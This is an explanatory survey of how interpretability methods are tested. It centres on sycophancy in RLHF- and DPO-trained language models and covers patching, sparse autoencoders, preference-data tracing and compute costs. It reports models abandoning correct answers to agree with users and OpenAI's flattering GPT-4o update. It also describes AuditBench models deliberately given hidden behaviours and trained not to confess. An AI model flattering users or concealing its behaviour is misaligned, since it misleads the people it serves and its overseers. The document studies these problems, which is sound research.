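# Choosing test environments for evaluating interpretability and explanation methods

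## What a test environment is and why explanations are hard to check

Interpretability research tries to explain why a neural network produces the outputs it does. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training data, but training sets the parameters, often billions of numbers, and nobody writes down the procedure those numbers carry out. Researchers have developed many methods for recovering parts of that procedure. To check whether a method gets it right, they have to try it on a particular network doing a particular task, and the choice of network and task limits what the trial can show.

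Flattery illustrates this difficulty. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that may each have contributed, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but doesn't isolate any one of them. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy and often study a narrow form that is easy to count. For example, a model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly will often switch to B if the prompt also includes "I believe the answer is B", where B is wrong. The task is then to explain why the model switches.

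One explanation is that the model learned to please users during training, because developers tune chat models to score well with human raters, and raters tend to like agreement. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, defend another. Language models revise their answers when new information enters the prompt, which is usually what a user wants, and on this account the model gives a user's bare assertion more weight than it deserves. Both explanations predict the answer B, so collecting more such answers would not show which is correct.

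Other experiments partly separate the two explanations. Shapira and colleagues gave four frontier models questions in which they varied who endorsed the wrong answer. A source that the prompt presented as credible swayed the models far more often than the user did, although the user swayed them more than a neutral third party did. The researchers then told the models that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the reply. The user's answer still swayed the models about as much. This result counts against the flattery explanation if flattery means adjusting to an audience, but less so if training has made agreement automatic, because an automatic response would persist even when the user won't see the reply. Both explanations may be true, since training for approval could have raised the weight models give to users' claims.

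*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats this as a general problem. Before claiming that an explanation is unique, a researcher has to work out which other explanations fit the measurements equally well. Whether the conclusion also holds in another setting is a separate question.

### Test environments and ground truth

A test environment is the model, task and data on which researchers try an explanation method, together with the rule for scoring it. When Shapira and colleagues looked for the internal source of sycophancy, they used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two models whose parameters anyone can download. The task was to answer questions from public quiz datasets after a user had pushed the model towards a wrong answer, and one score was how often the model changed its initial answer.

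Ground truth is the correct explanation of a model's answer, known independently of the method under test. The quiz datasets don't include it, because their answer keys show only which answers are correct, not why the model chose the answer it did.

### How preference training works

The flattery story depends on the details of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the three-step procedure that turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant.

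The developers begin with imitation, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect examples of good answers and train the model to reproduce them.

Next they train a reward model. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a separate network learns to give each answer a score r that accounts for their choices. The usual formula sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

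σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%.

Then comes optimisation. The chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process tends to find odd text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If π₀ is the model after imitation and π is the model in training, the quantity to maximise for a prompt x and an answer y is, on average over the answers that π writes,

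r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ).

The number β sets the size of the penalty for drift. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become four times as likely as it was at the start loses about 0.14 points of reward.

Sycophancy could enter training when people compare answers. If they favour replies that share their premises, the reward model can learn to reward agreement, and optimisation can then amplify this (*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, 2026). *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that human raters and reward models both sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. But *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) later re-examined three preference datasets and found that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average. There were many ties, and the largest margins were often in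 cases where agreement was appropriate. The data therefore contain some pressure towards agreement, which varies with the subject and with how the raters worked.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a shortcut through the same procedure. It rests on a piece of algebra. For the penalised objective above, the best possible model satisfies

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

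The chat model's own probabilities therefore already imply a reward. In a comparison of two answers to one prompt the extra term cancels, so developers can put the implied rewards straight into the rater formula. They train on pairs of a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ by minimising

−log σ( β · log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β · log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ).

This removes the separate reward model and the cycle of writing and scoring answers. The formula still includes the starting model π₀, which restrains the trained model from drifting away from it. Anyone who wants to explain a DPO-trained model has no separate reward model to inspect.

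Commercial training is more complicated than either recipe. OpenAI describes supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on many reward signals at once, covering correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. It suspects that the April changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

### The basic methods

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a vector of numbers, the activation, and updates that vector layer by layer. Attention heads within each layer move information from one token to another. The model then converts the final activation into a score, or logit, for every token that might come next.

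Gradient attribution scores parts of the input or the network by how strongly a small change in them would change the output. If a network computes 3a + 0.1b, the gradient is 3 for a and 0.1 for b, so a gets most of the credit. These scores can mislead because they reflect only small changes. Suppose the output equals a up to a = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At a = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gets no credit, even though setting a to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0.

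The same idea works for a network's weights. Let ℓ be the loss, which is low when the model assigns a given response high probability. For a weight w, the product −w · ∂ℓ/∂w estimates how much the loss would rise if w were set to zero. Shapira and colleagues used this estimate to choose 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported sycophantic answers, while sparing weights that mattered for ordinary answers. When they set the 1,000 weights to zero, sycophancy fell and general performance stayed close to the original. The models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources, as expected if the credulity explanation is right. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, with no user opinions, they recovered roughly a third of the same weights. Repeating the original selection on fresh samples recovered 70–85%, so the overlap is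 substantial but well short of complete.

Activation patching swaps a component's activation for the value it takes on another input. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) give an example in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*. A researcher runs a model on a prompt about the capital of France and stores its activations, then runs it on the same prompt about Italy, but overwrites one component's activation with the stored French value. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries something that distinguishes the two prompts. This tests whether the component is enough to restore an answer. Copying the Italian value into the French run tests whether the component is necessary for the answer. Patching cannot detect whatever the two prompts share. As Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in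 Mechanistic Interpretability*, comparing France and Italy cannot locate the components that make the answer a city.

A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given task. The standard small example, which Rai and colleagues also use, is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. Suppose a passage contains the name Dursley, split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and the token "D" appears again later. One attention head has marked "urs" as the token that followed the first "D". A second head, working at the new "D", uses that mark to raise the score of "urs". Researchers usually find circuits by patching components and connections one at a time. They then check whether the circuit alone reproduces the network's behaviour on the task, whether it includes unnecessary parts, and whether it omits parts that matter.

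A sparse autoencoder (SAE) divides a network by features instead of components. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in activation space. On the token "dog", a model might represent "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" at once. Networks appear to represent more features than their activations have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. They interfere when several are active together, but cause little confusion if only one is usually active. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them. Its training penalises both approximation errors and the use of many directions. In the example, a successful autoencoder would recover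 the three directions. A person or another model then has to name each direction by looking at the inputs that activate it, and can misname a direction that the autoencoder recovered correctly.

The logit lens decodes a middle-layer activation as if it came from the final layer and lists the highest-scoring words. If the top words are "pancakes", "coffee" and "bread", the activation probably encodes something about breakfast. Rai and colleagues caution that this evidence is only correlational. In the early layers of some models, the lens mostly returns the input word.

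Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, combined the logit lens with patching to study sycophancy. In Llama-3.1-8B, prompts with and without a user's wrong opinion gave similar readings through the first ten layers. The readings diverged between layers 16 and 19, after which the model favored the user's answer when the opinion was present. The researchers concluded that the opinion overrides learned knowledge. But they also observed that with the opinion present, the model never developed a strong preference for the correct answer, so it is hard to say that one was overridden. Swapping activations between the two kinds of prompt increased or decreased sycophancy, but they made the swap at layer 32, the model's last layer, where the answer is almost finished. A swap there would change the answer whether the model was flattering the user or had accepted the opinion as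 true.

### The ground-truth problem

Wang and colleagues and Shapira and colleagues studied the internals of models from the same two families, at the same sizes. One group describes an override of knowledge, and the other describes a general updating process that gives users too much weight. These may be two descriptions of one mechanism, or one of them may be wrong. Nobody can look up the answer, because training leaves no record of the algorithm it produces.

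Sharkey and colleagues cite past explanations that failed basic sanity checks, convincing interpretations that later proved false, and cases where different methods explained the same phenomenon differently. They recommend treating every explanation as a hypothesis and testing whether it predicts what the network will do, for instance when a researcher removes a component. Testing predictions helps, but it can't separate two explanations that make the same predictions on every available test.

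One remedy is to build a test case whose correct explanation is known in advance. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* altered datasets so that it was known which features deserved credit, then found several deficiencies in saliency maps, rationales and attention, three common ways of explaining a prediction. Other researchers compile a known algorithm directly into a network's weights, or train a chat model to have a particular hidden behaviour. However, the resulting models may be unlike any that ordinary training produces. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin Moreno and colleagues, 2024) notes that compiled networks have a known circuit but lack the realistic weights of naturally trained networks, whose circuits are unknown. It presents models intended to have both a known circuit and realistic weights.

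Researchers have argued on public forums about how far such attempts can go. Those in favour say that a method should first recover answers that somebody already knows. They point to a well-known exercise in which scientists applied standard neuroscience tools to a 6502 microprocessor, a chip that engineers understand completely. The analyses produced plausible stories but missed how the chip works. A test of this sort catches a bad method with little effort. It also replaces many doubts about the method with a single doubt about whether the constructed network is realistic enough, and builders can work on that one.

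Sceptics accept that known answers are valuable but deny that methods can be scored by how well they recover them. Builders who train a network realistically cannot be sure it learned the intended algorithm, while those who force the algorithm on it cannot be sure that the algorithm, or the way they imposed it, resembles anything natural. Coding benchmarks avoid this problem because a program either passes its tests or fails them. On this view, researchers still need controls, rival hypotheses and other ordinary scientific precautions even when a method scores well on constructed networks.

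A further objection is that whoever builds a test must first decide which vocabulary a correct explanation should use. A full list of a network's weights explains its behaviour exactly, but no one can read it, while a readable summary such as "this network recognises cats" leaves out nearly everything. Any useful ground truth falls somewhere between the two. Choosing the vocabulary is easy for a network that adds numbers, but much harder for a behaviour such as "flattery", because people disagree about what the word means.

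The sceptics seem right that no way of constructing a test network removes the doubt about whether it is realistic. That doubt limits what a method's success on the network proves. But a method that fails on a network whose workings are fully known still has a problem that needs explaining, however artificial the network is.

### Four criteria for comparing settings

Four questions make it possible to compare one test environment with another.

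Test environments differ in how well anyone knows the correct explanation. Someone who wrote the network's weights knows its algorithm. If they wrote only the training data, they know what the network had the chance to learn but may still be wrong about what it did learn. With an ordinary chat model, there may be only indirect evidence, such as whether an explanation predicts the effect of an intervention.

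Resemblance is how closely the test model matches the models the researcher ultimately cares about, including in size, training procedure and task. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, observe that many studies examine the prediction of a single next token, whereas people use language models to write at length. Small differences can matter. Wang and colleagues tested seven models of around seven billion parameters and found that a user's claimed expertise hardly changed how often the model gave in, by 4.4% at most. The frontier models that Shapira and colleagues tested followed a source more often the higher its stated accuracy. The newer models may be more sensitive to credentials, or models may treat a user's claim of expertise differently from a source's track record. We can't tell which from these two results, because both the models and the wording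 changed.

Interpretability methods require computing, labour and access to the model. Patching every component of a network separately takes at least one run per component, so researchers often use gradient estimates instead, which need only two forward passes and one backward pass for all the components. Human time can be a tighter limit than computing, because someone has to propose a role for each component and design an experiment to check it. Most of these methods also need a model's weights and activations, which the companies that own the most capable models often keep private.

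The last criterion is whether simpler means would find the same answer. The methods above are white-box methods, which use a model's internal activations or weights, while black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs. If a few well-chosen questions to the model reveal as much as a laborious internal analysis, the environment gives no evidence that the analysis was worth doing. Orgad and colleagues want interpretability methods to beat prompting and fine-tuning, and they cite AxBench, a benchmark for steering model behaviour, on which prompting and fine-tuning often did better. Even good work can fare badly in this comparison. In the study of flattery, Shapira and colleagues needed only prompts and replies to show that hiding the answer from the user made little difference.

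## Why RLHF-trained language models are used to demonstrate explanation methods

A chat model trained on human preferences closely resembles the systems that explanation methods are meant for, but it provides little ground truth for checking an explanation. Researchers have still used such models to demonstrate explanation methods, for four reasons. First, people rely on these models. Second, a model may have learned something other than what its raters wanted, so an explanation could uncover a real fault. Third, the version from before preference training is often still available, so researchers can compare the two closely. Fourth, researchers can replace the human raters with a written rule, so they know exactly what the training rewarded.

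### People use these models

If preference training shapes the assistants people consult, a method that can't explain its effects leaves out much of what matters. An early tutorial from EleutherAI, a research group known for its open language models, made roughly this argument. Its author noted that little interpretability work had studied RLHF models, partly because of their size and complexity and a lack of software, and hoped that such work would eventually address planning, deception and internal goals.

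The early demonstrations, however, used small models rather than the ones people used. The tutorial had GPT-2 small, with about 124 million parameters, continue film reviews. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (released in 2023, published in 2024), Marks, Abdullah and colleagues ran their main experiment on models of 70, 125 and 160 million parameters. They added Gemma-2b, which has about two billion, for two further tasks. Each of their DPO runs took about six hours on a single graphics card, far less than a full-size chat model needs.

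A GPT-2-sized RLHF model is therefore itself a toy model with one realistic feature, the training procedure it shares with commercial assistants. It differs from them in size and task, so the fact that millions of people use chatbots is a weak reason to choose it. More recent studies have narrowed the gap in size, one using models of up to 7 billion parameters and another up to 70 billion.

### A written rule in place of the raters

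Marks and colleagues wanted to measure the gap between the feedback a model received and what it learned from that feedback. They define "learned feedback patterns" as the changes in a model's activations that result from preference training and improve its outputs' scores. They reasoned that if a model has learned its feedback accurately, the feedback should be predictable from the activations. Where the prediction and the true feedback differ, the model may have learned something else.

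This requires knowing the true feedback, and human raters don't come with a formula. The researchers therefore turned to VADER, a published list of words that human annotators had scored from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive), with each score an average of ten ratings. The models had to continue the opening of a film review, and the reward for the resulting text was

reward = (1/5) × (sum of the VADER scores of its words), limited to the range from −10 to 10.

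A text whose only scored words are "great" (3.1) and "bad" (−2.5) earns 0.12. The limits are there because training collapsed without them. The models then learned to raise this reward through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. The experimenter knows what the training rewarded, word by word, which no one knows for a commercial chat model.

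To estimate what the models had learned, the team picked the five layers whose weights had changed most (out of only six in Pythia-70m) and trained sparse autoencoders on the activations there. They then built sets of three sentences that differ in one word, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". For each set, they measured how far the autoencoder's output for "great" was from its output for "okay", then did the same for "awful" and made that distance negative.

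Finally, they trained a probe, a small model that predicts some quantity from a network's activations. The probe was a linear regression that predicted a word's signed distance, rescaled to the range of the reward. If the tuned model's activations reflect the reward, the probe's prediction for a word should be close to the word's VADER score.

| Model | Rank correlation with VADER | p-value | Positive words given the right sign | Negative words given the right sign |
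|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 0.26 | 81.4% | 92.2% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 0.014 | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 0.48 | 76.4% | 84.2% |
| Untrained regression | −0.037 | 0.55 | not reported | not reported |

The correlation is Kendall's tau, which is the chance that two randomly chosen words come in the same order on both lists minus the chance that they come in opposite orders. The best value, 0.093, means that about 55% of pairs came in the right order. This is a very weak correlation, although Marks and colleagues describe it as high. The other two models show no reliable correlation.

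The probes did much better when they only had to tell positive feedback from negative. They gave most words the right sign. In the two further tasks, the researchers used DPO, once with Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers and once with data that favoured toxic answers. The probes classified the feedback in these tasks correctly at least 99.8% of the time on all four models.

That accuracy may be weak evidence about the effects of preference training. The researchers assigned the plus and minus signs themselves, so a probe only had to learn which group a text belonged to. A language model probably represents "great" and "awful", or polite and toxic text, differently before it receives any feedback. Running the same probes on the untuned models would have shown how much the tuning contributed, but the only baseline was a regression with random weights.

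The VADER rule shows what the training rewarded but not what the model learned, so it can't settle why a probe's output differs from the reward. For example, "precious" has a VADER score of 2.7, yet the probe for GPT-Neo-125m gave it −0.81. Perhaps the model never learned that the word earned a reward, or perhaps it did and the probe missed it. Marks and colleagues suggest that a linear probe may be too simple to recover word-level rewards, and that the models may not have learned the finer differences in reward. In support of the second explanation, they found smaller errors for words that Pythia-160m generated often.

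The researchers also ran a check that started from the autoencoder features instead of the probe. GPT-4 described the features and judged which were relevant to the task. When the probe predicted strongly positive feedback, the relevant features were active two to five times as often as the average feature. Switching these features off lowered the average reward from 2.07 to 1.96 in Pythia-70m and from 1.95 to 1.69 in Pythia-160m, but left it at 1.43 in GPT-Neo-125m. The researchers did not report switching off an equal number of unrelated features, so it is unclear whether the drops had anything to do with relevance.

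In a related run on Pythia-70m, GPT-4 described 21 of 50 sampled features as detecting opinions or reviews of films, compared with 13 of 50 in the untuned model. The researchers doubted that so many features in an untuned model really detected film opinions. They suspected that the descriptions mentioned films because every text used to activate the features was a film review. If so, the choice of test data had affected the explanations. They also acknowledged that sparse autoencoders can learn features that the model doesn't use, and that their method doesn't explain how features combine to produce an output.

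### The model before tuning

The EleutherAI tutorial relied on a different advantage, which is that an untuned version of the same model exists. The tutorial took a version of GPT-2 that wrote film reviews of every kind and tuned it to write only negative ones. The reward was the probability, according to a sentiment classifier, that a review was negative. Training could change only the last two of the model's twelve layers, numbered 10 and 11.

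The test used one prompt, "This movie was really", which the original model continued with "good" and the tuned model with "bad". The score was the logit of "bad" minus the logit of "good". It was −0.09 in the original model, where the two words were about equally likely, and 2.02 in the tuned model, where "bad" was about seven and a half times as likely as "good".

The logit lens gave identical readings for the two models until layer 10. Training couldn't alter the earlier layers, so this was a small check against a known answer. Within layer 10, the feed-forward block (the part of a layer other than attention) contributed by far the most to the preference for "bad". Attention heads 4 and 9 in that layer also behaved differently in the two models.

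The author then used patching to find which differences mattered. Patching usually copies activations between two prompts, but here the author copied them from the tuned model into the original, using the same prompt for both. Copying the activations that enter a layer made the original more negative only at layer 11, at the last word of the prompt. That position is unsurprising, since the model predicts the next word from it. Among single heads, those in layer 11 had the largest effects, especially head 10. Copying heads 4 and 9 of layer 10 together switched the original model from "good" to "bad".

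The switch was less decisive than it sounds, because the original model preferred "good" by only 0.09. The two models' scores were 2.1 apart, so a patch that closed about 4% of that gap was enough to reverse the answer. The author said that the patches did not recover the full effect and that the study covered only a limited prompt. Patching found components that push one sentence towards "bad", but the author left testing whether the same heads make whole reviews negative for later work.

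Even so, the matched comparison seems to me the best of the four reasons.

The tuned model differs from the original GPT-2 only in the two layers that the tuning changed, whereas two unrelated networks would differ in many ways. But comparing the two models can explain only what the tuning changed. For example, the original GPT-2 could already write a negative review, and the comparison doesn't show how.

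### Tracing answers back to the preference data

A tuned model can also differ from what its raters wanted because the comparisons were poor. In one widely used dataset, somebody asks where to learn about selling on Amazon. The preferred answer recommends "this page" without saying which page, while the rejected answer lists specific places to look. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, December 2025) cites this example and presents a method that explains a bad answer by identifying the comparisons that led to it.

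The method exploits the form of the reward model. Its last step is linear: it takes the final activation for a prompt and an answer, φ(x, y), and computes the reward as a weighted sum, θ · φ(x, y). Training on a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ pushes up θ · (φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻)). A bad answer is then likely to earn a high reward if its own φ resembles such differences. The algorithm looks for training pairs whose differences can be mixed to reproduce it:

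φ(bad answer) = Σ ωᵢ · ( φ(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − φ(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻) ), with weights ωᵢ that are never negative and add up to 1.

Because the last step is linear, the same weights divide up the reward. If two pairs have reward margins of 2 and 1 and receive weights of 0.7 and 0.3, they account for a reward of 1.7. Many mixtures may fit, so the algorithm adds pairs one at a time, nearest first, until some mixture fits. If no mixture of the whole dataset fits, it explains the closest point that a mixture does fit.

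In the paper's worked example, a user has an interview at a coffee shop and wants to look professional. The model suggests soft leggings or high-rise jeans with a loose tee. One of the pairs the algorithm picked out is a conversation about comfortable, casual trousers for girls, in which the preferred answer recommends leggings. Leggings were a reasonable suggestion in that conversation but are poor advice for an interview.

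Liu and colleagues tested the method on dialogue and summarisation, using models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. About a quarter of the answers to 500 validation prompts fell below the study's quality threshold, and the algorithm traced these to roughly 2% of the reward model's training pairs. The researchers reversed the effect of those pairs on the reward model, then tuned the chat model again on the prompts it had answered badly. On new prompts, GPT-4 preferred the repaired models to the SFT model 72.5–80.4% of the time, while it preferred ordinary RLHF models to the SFT model 66.8–71.2% of the time.

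The paper treats improvement on the badly answered prompts as evidence that its explanations are correct. GPT-4 preferred the repaired answers to those prompts in 73–81% of cases. Without a penalty that protects the good answers, the figure rose to 84–92%, although the algorithm for finding the pairs was the same. The score therefore depends heavily on how the repair is done. A more direct test would be to unlearn an equal number of randomly chosen pairs, or to plant misleading pairs and see whether the algorithm finds them, but the paper reports neither.

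In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (June 2026), Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, examining a preference dataset to predict what a model would learn from it, then training the model to check. Their main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, an openly available dataset.

They ran a sparse autoencoder over the chosen and rejected responses and grouped features that tend to be active together. They also grouped the response pairs by subject, ignoring which response was the chosen one. For each combination of a subject and a feature group they computed

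Δ = (average lean towards the chosen response within the subject) − (the same average for all other pairs).

Suppose refusal features are more active in the chosen response than in the rejected one, by 0.3 in pairs about weapons and by 0.1 in other pairs. Then Δ is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and the model should learn to refuse more when weapons come up. Subtracting helps correct for length, since chosen responses may activate more features simply because they are longer. The researchers kept only combinations whose Δ had the same sign in both halves of the data.

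After DPO training, the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how feature groups changed (R² = 0.9). Grouping the data by prompt gave an R² of only 0.58, partly because many of the groups covered only about 0.1% of the data. These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, since the test prompts came from Dolci and the same kind of autoencoder features were used for both prediction and measurement. However, separate behavioural tests supported several predictions. The analysis had found examples that teach compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model refused fewer harmful requests on standard benchmarks. The analysis had also found signs of flattery in answers about speculative physics, and this flattery increased after training.

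Bhalla and colleagues then tried to stop the model from learning such behaviours. One approach, reward shaping, replaced the reward r with r − λs, where s measures how strongly a response expresses the unwanted concept and λ sets the strength of the correction. Across four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, only reward shaping fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt were harder to prevent. On average, the best intervention reduced all four that they tried, but the effect was statistically reliable for only one, inventing web links in answers on sensitive subjects.

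The formatting experiment is a particularly good test of explanation methods because a simple text search can count bold type, tables and emojis. Interventions aimed at one of these often also reduced the others. For instance, a linear probe meant to detect bold type seemed to respond to decorative formatting in general. Someone who looked only at the drop in bold type would have wrongly accepted the probe's label. Sparse autoencoder features were more specific but removed less of the formatting overall.

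### What the label "RLHF-trained" covers

The Llama model in that experiment was trained with SFT and then DPO, so strictly speaking it had no reinforcement learning. Bhalla and colleagues describe current post-training as a choice among DPO and its relatives, reinforcement learning with a reward model or with answers that a program can check, and imitation of a teacher model. OpenAI also describes using many reward signals at once in its own training. "RLHF-trained" therefore describes only part of what made such a model behave as it does.

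The choice of tuning method may matter to anyone studying a model's internals. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared four pairs of models of about 7 billion parameters before and after tuning. They used gradients to estimate how much each connection between components mattered while the models solved mathematics problems. To keep the comparison fair, they used only problems that both versions had solved with answers of similar length.

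They conclude that reinforcement learning makes the connections stronger and spreads activity across more of them, while DPO has weak or inconsistent effects. On one benchmark, MATH, the average connection strength rose in a PPO-trained Mistral model at all four answer lengths they tried. In the DPO-trained model, it rose slightly at one length and fell slightly at two. On a second benchmark, however, the average fell at three of the four lengths in a DeepSeek model trained with another reinforcement learning algorithm. They also tested only one DPO pair, from a different model family, so the difference could come from the family rather than the training method. If the difference is real, a method that detects the effects of PPO could find little in a DPO-trained model even if the method works.

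The label "RLHF-trained" can mislead, because a model may already be sycophantic before preference training begins. When Bhalla and colleagues ran general sycophancy tests on their Llama model, it already scored high after SFT, and DPO changed the score only slightly. Apart from the physics examples, they found little in the preference data that taught flattery. A researcher who compared this model before and after DPO would find almost no difference in sycophancy and might conclude that the explanation method had failed. To find the source, they would have to examine the model before SFT, and perhaps its pretraining data.

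## What it costs to explain a full-size chat model

The cost of explaining a chat model comes from making the test model, running the explanation method, and checking the explanation. For a model with 70 billion parameters, such as the larger Llama models that Meta lets anyone download, adding a new behaviour has become fairly cheap. Running a method on it can take from a few seconds to hundreds of thousands of hours of chip time, depending on the method. The cost of checking the result is the hardest to estimate, because much of it is people's time.

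### Making the test model

PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, keeps up to four networks in memory: the chat model in training (called the policy), a frozen copy of the starting model used to penalize drift from it, the reward model and a value network. The value network predicts the reward while the answer is still incomplete, and PPO makes a token more likely if the answer turns out better than predicted.

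Models usually store each weight in two bytes, so 70 billion weights take up 140 GB and four networks of that size take up 560 GB. That would fill seven Nvidia H100 chips (GPUs), which have 80 GB of memory each. Developers can reduce this by using smaller reward and value networks. But a network in training commonly needs about 16 bytes per weight, because the training software also stores a gradient, a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. The policy and the value network both need this extra memory, which brings the total for four full-size networks to about 2,520 GB, or 32 H100s.

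DPO needs neither the reward model nor the value network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) saves more by freezing the original weights and learning a small correction to each weight matrix. An 8,192 by 8,192 matrix contains 67 million weights. A rank-64 LoRA adapter corrects it with the product of an 8,192 by 64 matrix and a 64 by 8,192 matrix, which together contain about one million weights. Adapters on every matrix of a 70-billion-parameter Llama add up to about 830 million trainable weights, or 1.2% of the model. Switching the adapters off restores the starting model, so DPO doesn't need a second copy of the model as its reference.

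| Training method | Full-size networks in memory | Weights alone | Weights and training state |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4 | 560 GB | 2,520 GB |
| DPO | 2 | 280 GB | 1,260 GB |
| DPO with LoRA | 1 | 142 GB | 153 GB |

These figures are calculated from a parameter count of 70 billion and exclude the memory needed to process the training text. LoRA saves much less time than memory, since every training token still has to pass through the whole model.

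Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used rank-64 adapters to give Llama 3.3 70B a series of hidden behaviours. They trained each adapter on either 6,000 conversations or 40,000 documents, then trained a second adapter to stop the model from confessing. They made 56 models this way.

Training a whole assistant takes much more computing. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 17,205 GPU-hours for supervised fine-tuning and 763 for the released reinforcement learning run, or about 4% as much, on H200s, a successor to the H100. The list excludes tests and discarded runs, so the project's total was higher. By contrast, the small transformers with known circuits that Arcuschin Moreno and colleagues trained usually took one to eight hours each on a single GPU.

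### Patching and cheaper estimates

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads. A 70-billion-parameter Llama has 80 layers with 64 heads each, or 5,120. Patching every head separately on 100 prompts takes 14,400 runs in GPT-2 small and 512,000 in Llama, about 36 times as many. The computation in a run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so each Llama run takes about 565 times as much (70 billion divided by 124 million). The same experiment therefore takes about 20,000 times as much computation in Llama.

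The Llama experiment is still practical despite that factor, because the GPT-2 experiment takes very little compute. A run takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so with prompts of 50 tokens the Llama experiment takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) bases its compute estimates on an H100 working at half its maximum speed, or about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that speed the Llama experiment takes about two hours and the GPT-2 experiment takes less than a second, although the GPT-2 experiment may run longer in practice because so small a model rarely keeps a chip fully busy.

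The compute required becomes a problem when researchers want to know how the heads are connected. Llama has about 12.9 million pairs of heads in different layers, compared with 9,504 in GPT-2 small. Patching each pair on 100 prompts would take about 5,000 H100-hours, even if researchers left out the feed-forward blocks.

Attribution patching avoids most of these runs by estimating the effect of each patch from a gradient:

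estimated effect = (new activation − original activation) · (gradient of the output with respect to that activation).

This method takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt, however many heads the model has. That is about as much compute as four forward passes, or about 400 for 100 prompts. Patching every head takes 1,280 times as much compute in Llama, but only 36 times as much in GPT-2 small.

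The estimate is accurate only if the output changes in a straight line between the two activations. In the earlier example, where the output stops rising at a = 1, the estimate misses the whole drop when a goes from 2 to 0. Integrated gradients, a common correction, averages the gradient over several points between the two values. Here the gradient is 0 for half the path and 1 for the other half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the change in a, −2, gives the correct drop of 1. Using ten points takes about 30 runs per prompt. Patching every head in Llama would still take more than 100 times as much compute.

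Arcuschin Moreno and colleagues compared these methods on 16 small transformers with known circuits. Plain gradient estimates for connections performed poorly, but with integrated gradients they were competitive with ACDC, a method that searches for a circuit by repeated patching. The correction therefore seems well worth the extra computation in small networks. Nobody can measure the loss of accuracy this way in a 70-billion-parameter chat model, because its circuits are unknown. A sensible precaution is to shortlist heads with gradients and then patch those heads directly. Patching 50 heads on 100 prompts takes about a minute of H100 time by the arithmetic above, although the shortlist will omit any head whose effect the gradients missed.

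### Learning a dictionary of features

Researchers who use patching have to run new computations for each new question. Training a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of compute, but researchers can then use its features for many questions about the same model.

To train one, researchers first run the model on a large amount of text and collect its activations. Llama's activations have 8,192 numbers, so a billion tokens at two bytes per number take up 16.4 terabytes for one layer and 1.3 petabytes for all 80. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes doing this for one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire collected activations for three billion tokens, about 33 terabytes after compression. At 100 tokens per second, this would have taken about a year. Goodfire modified software for serving chat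 models and reached 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs. At that speed, ten machines finish in six hours, using 480 GPU-hours. Goodfire says a simpler method on the same hardware would have taken nearly a week.

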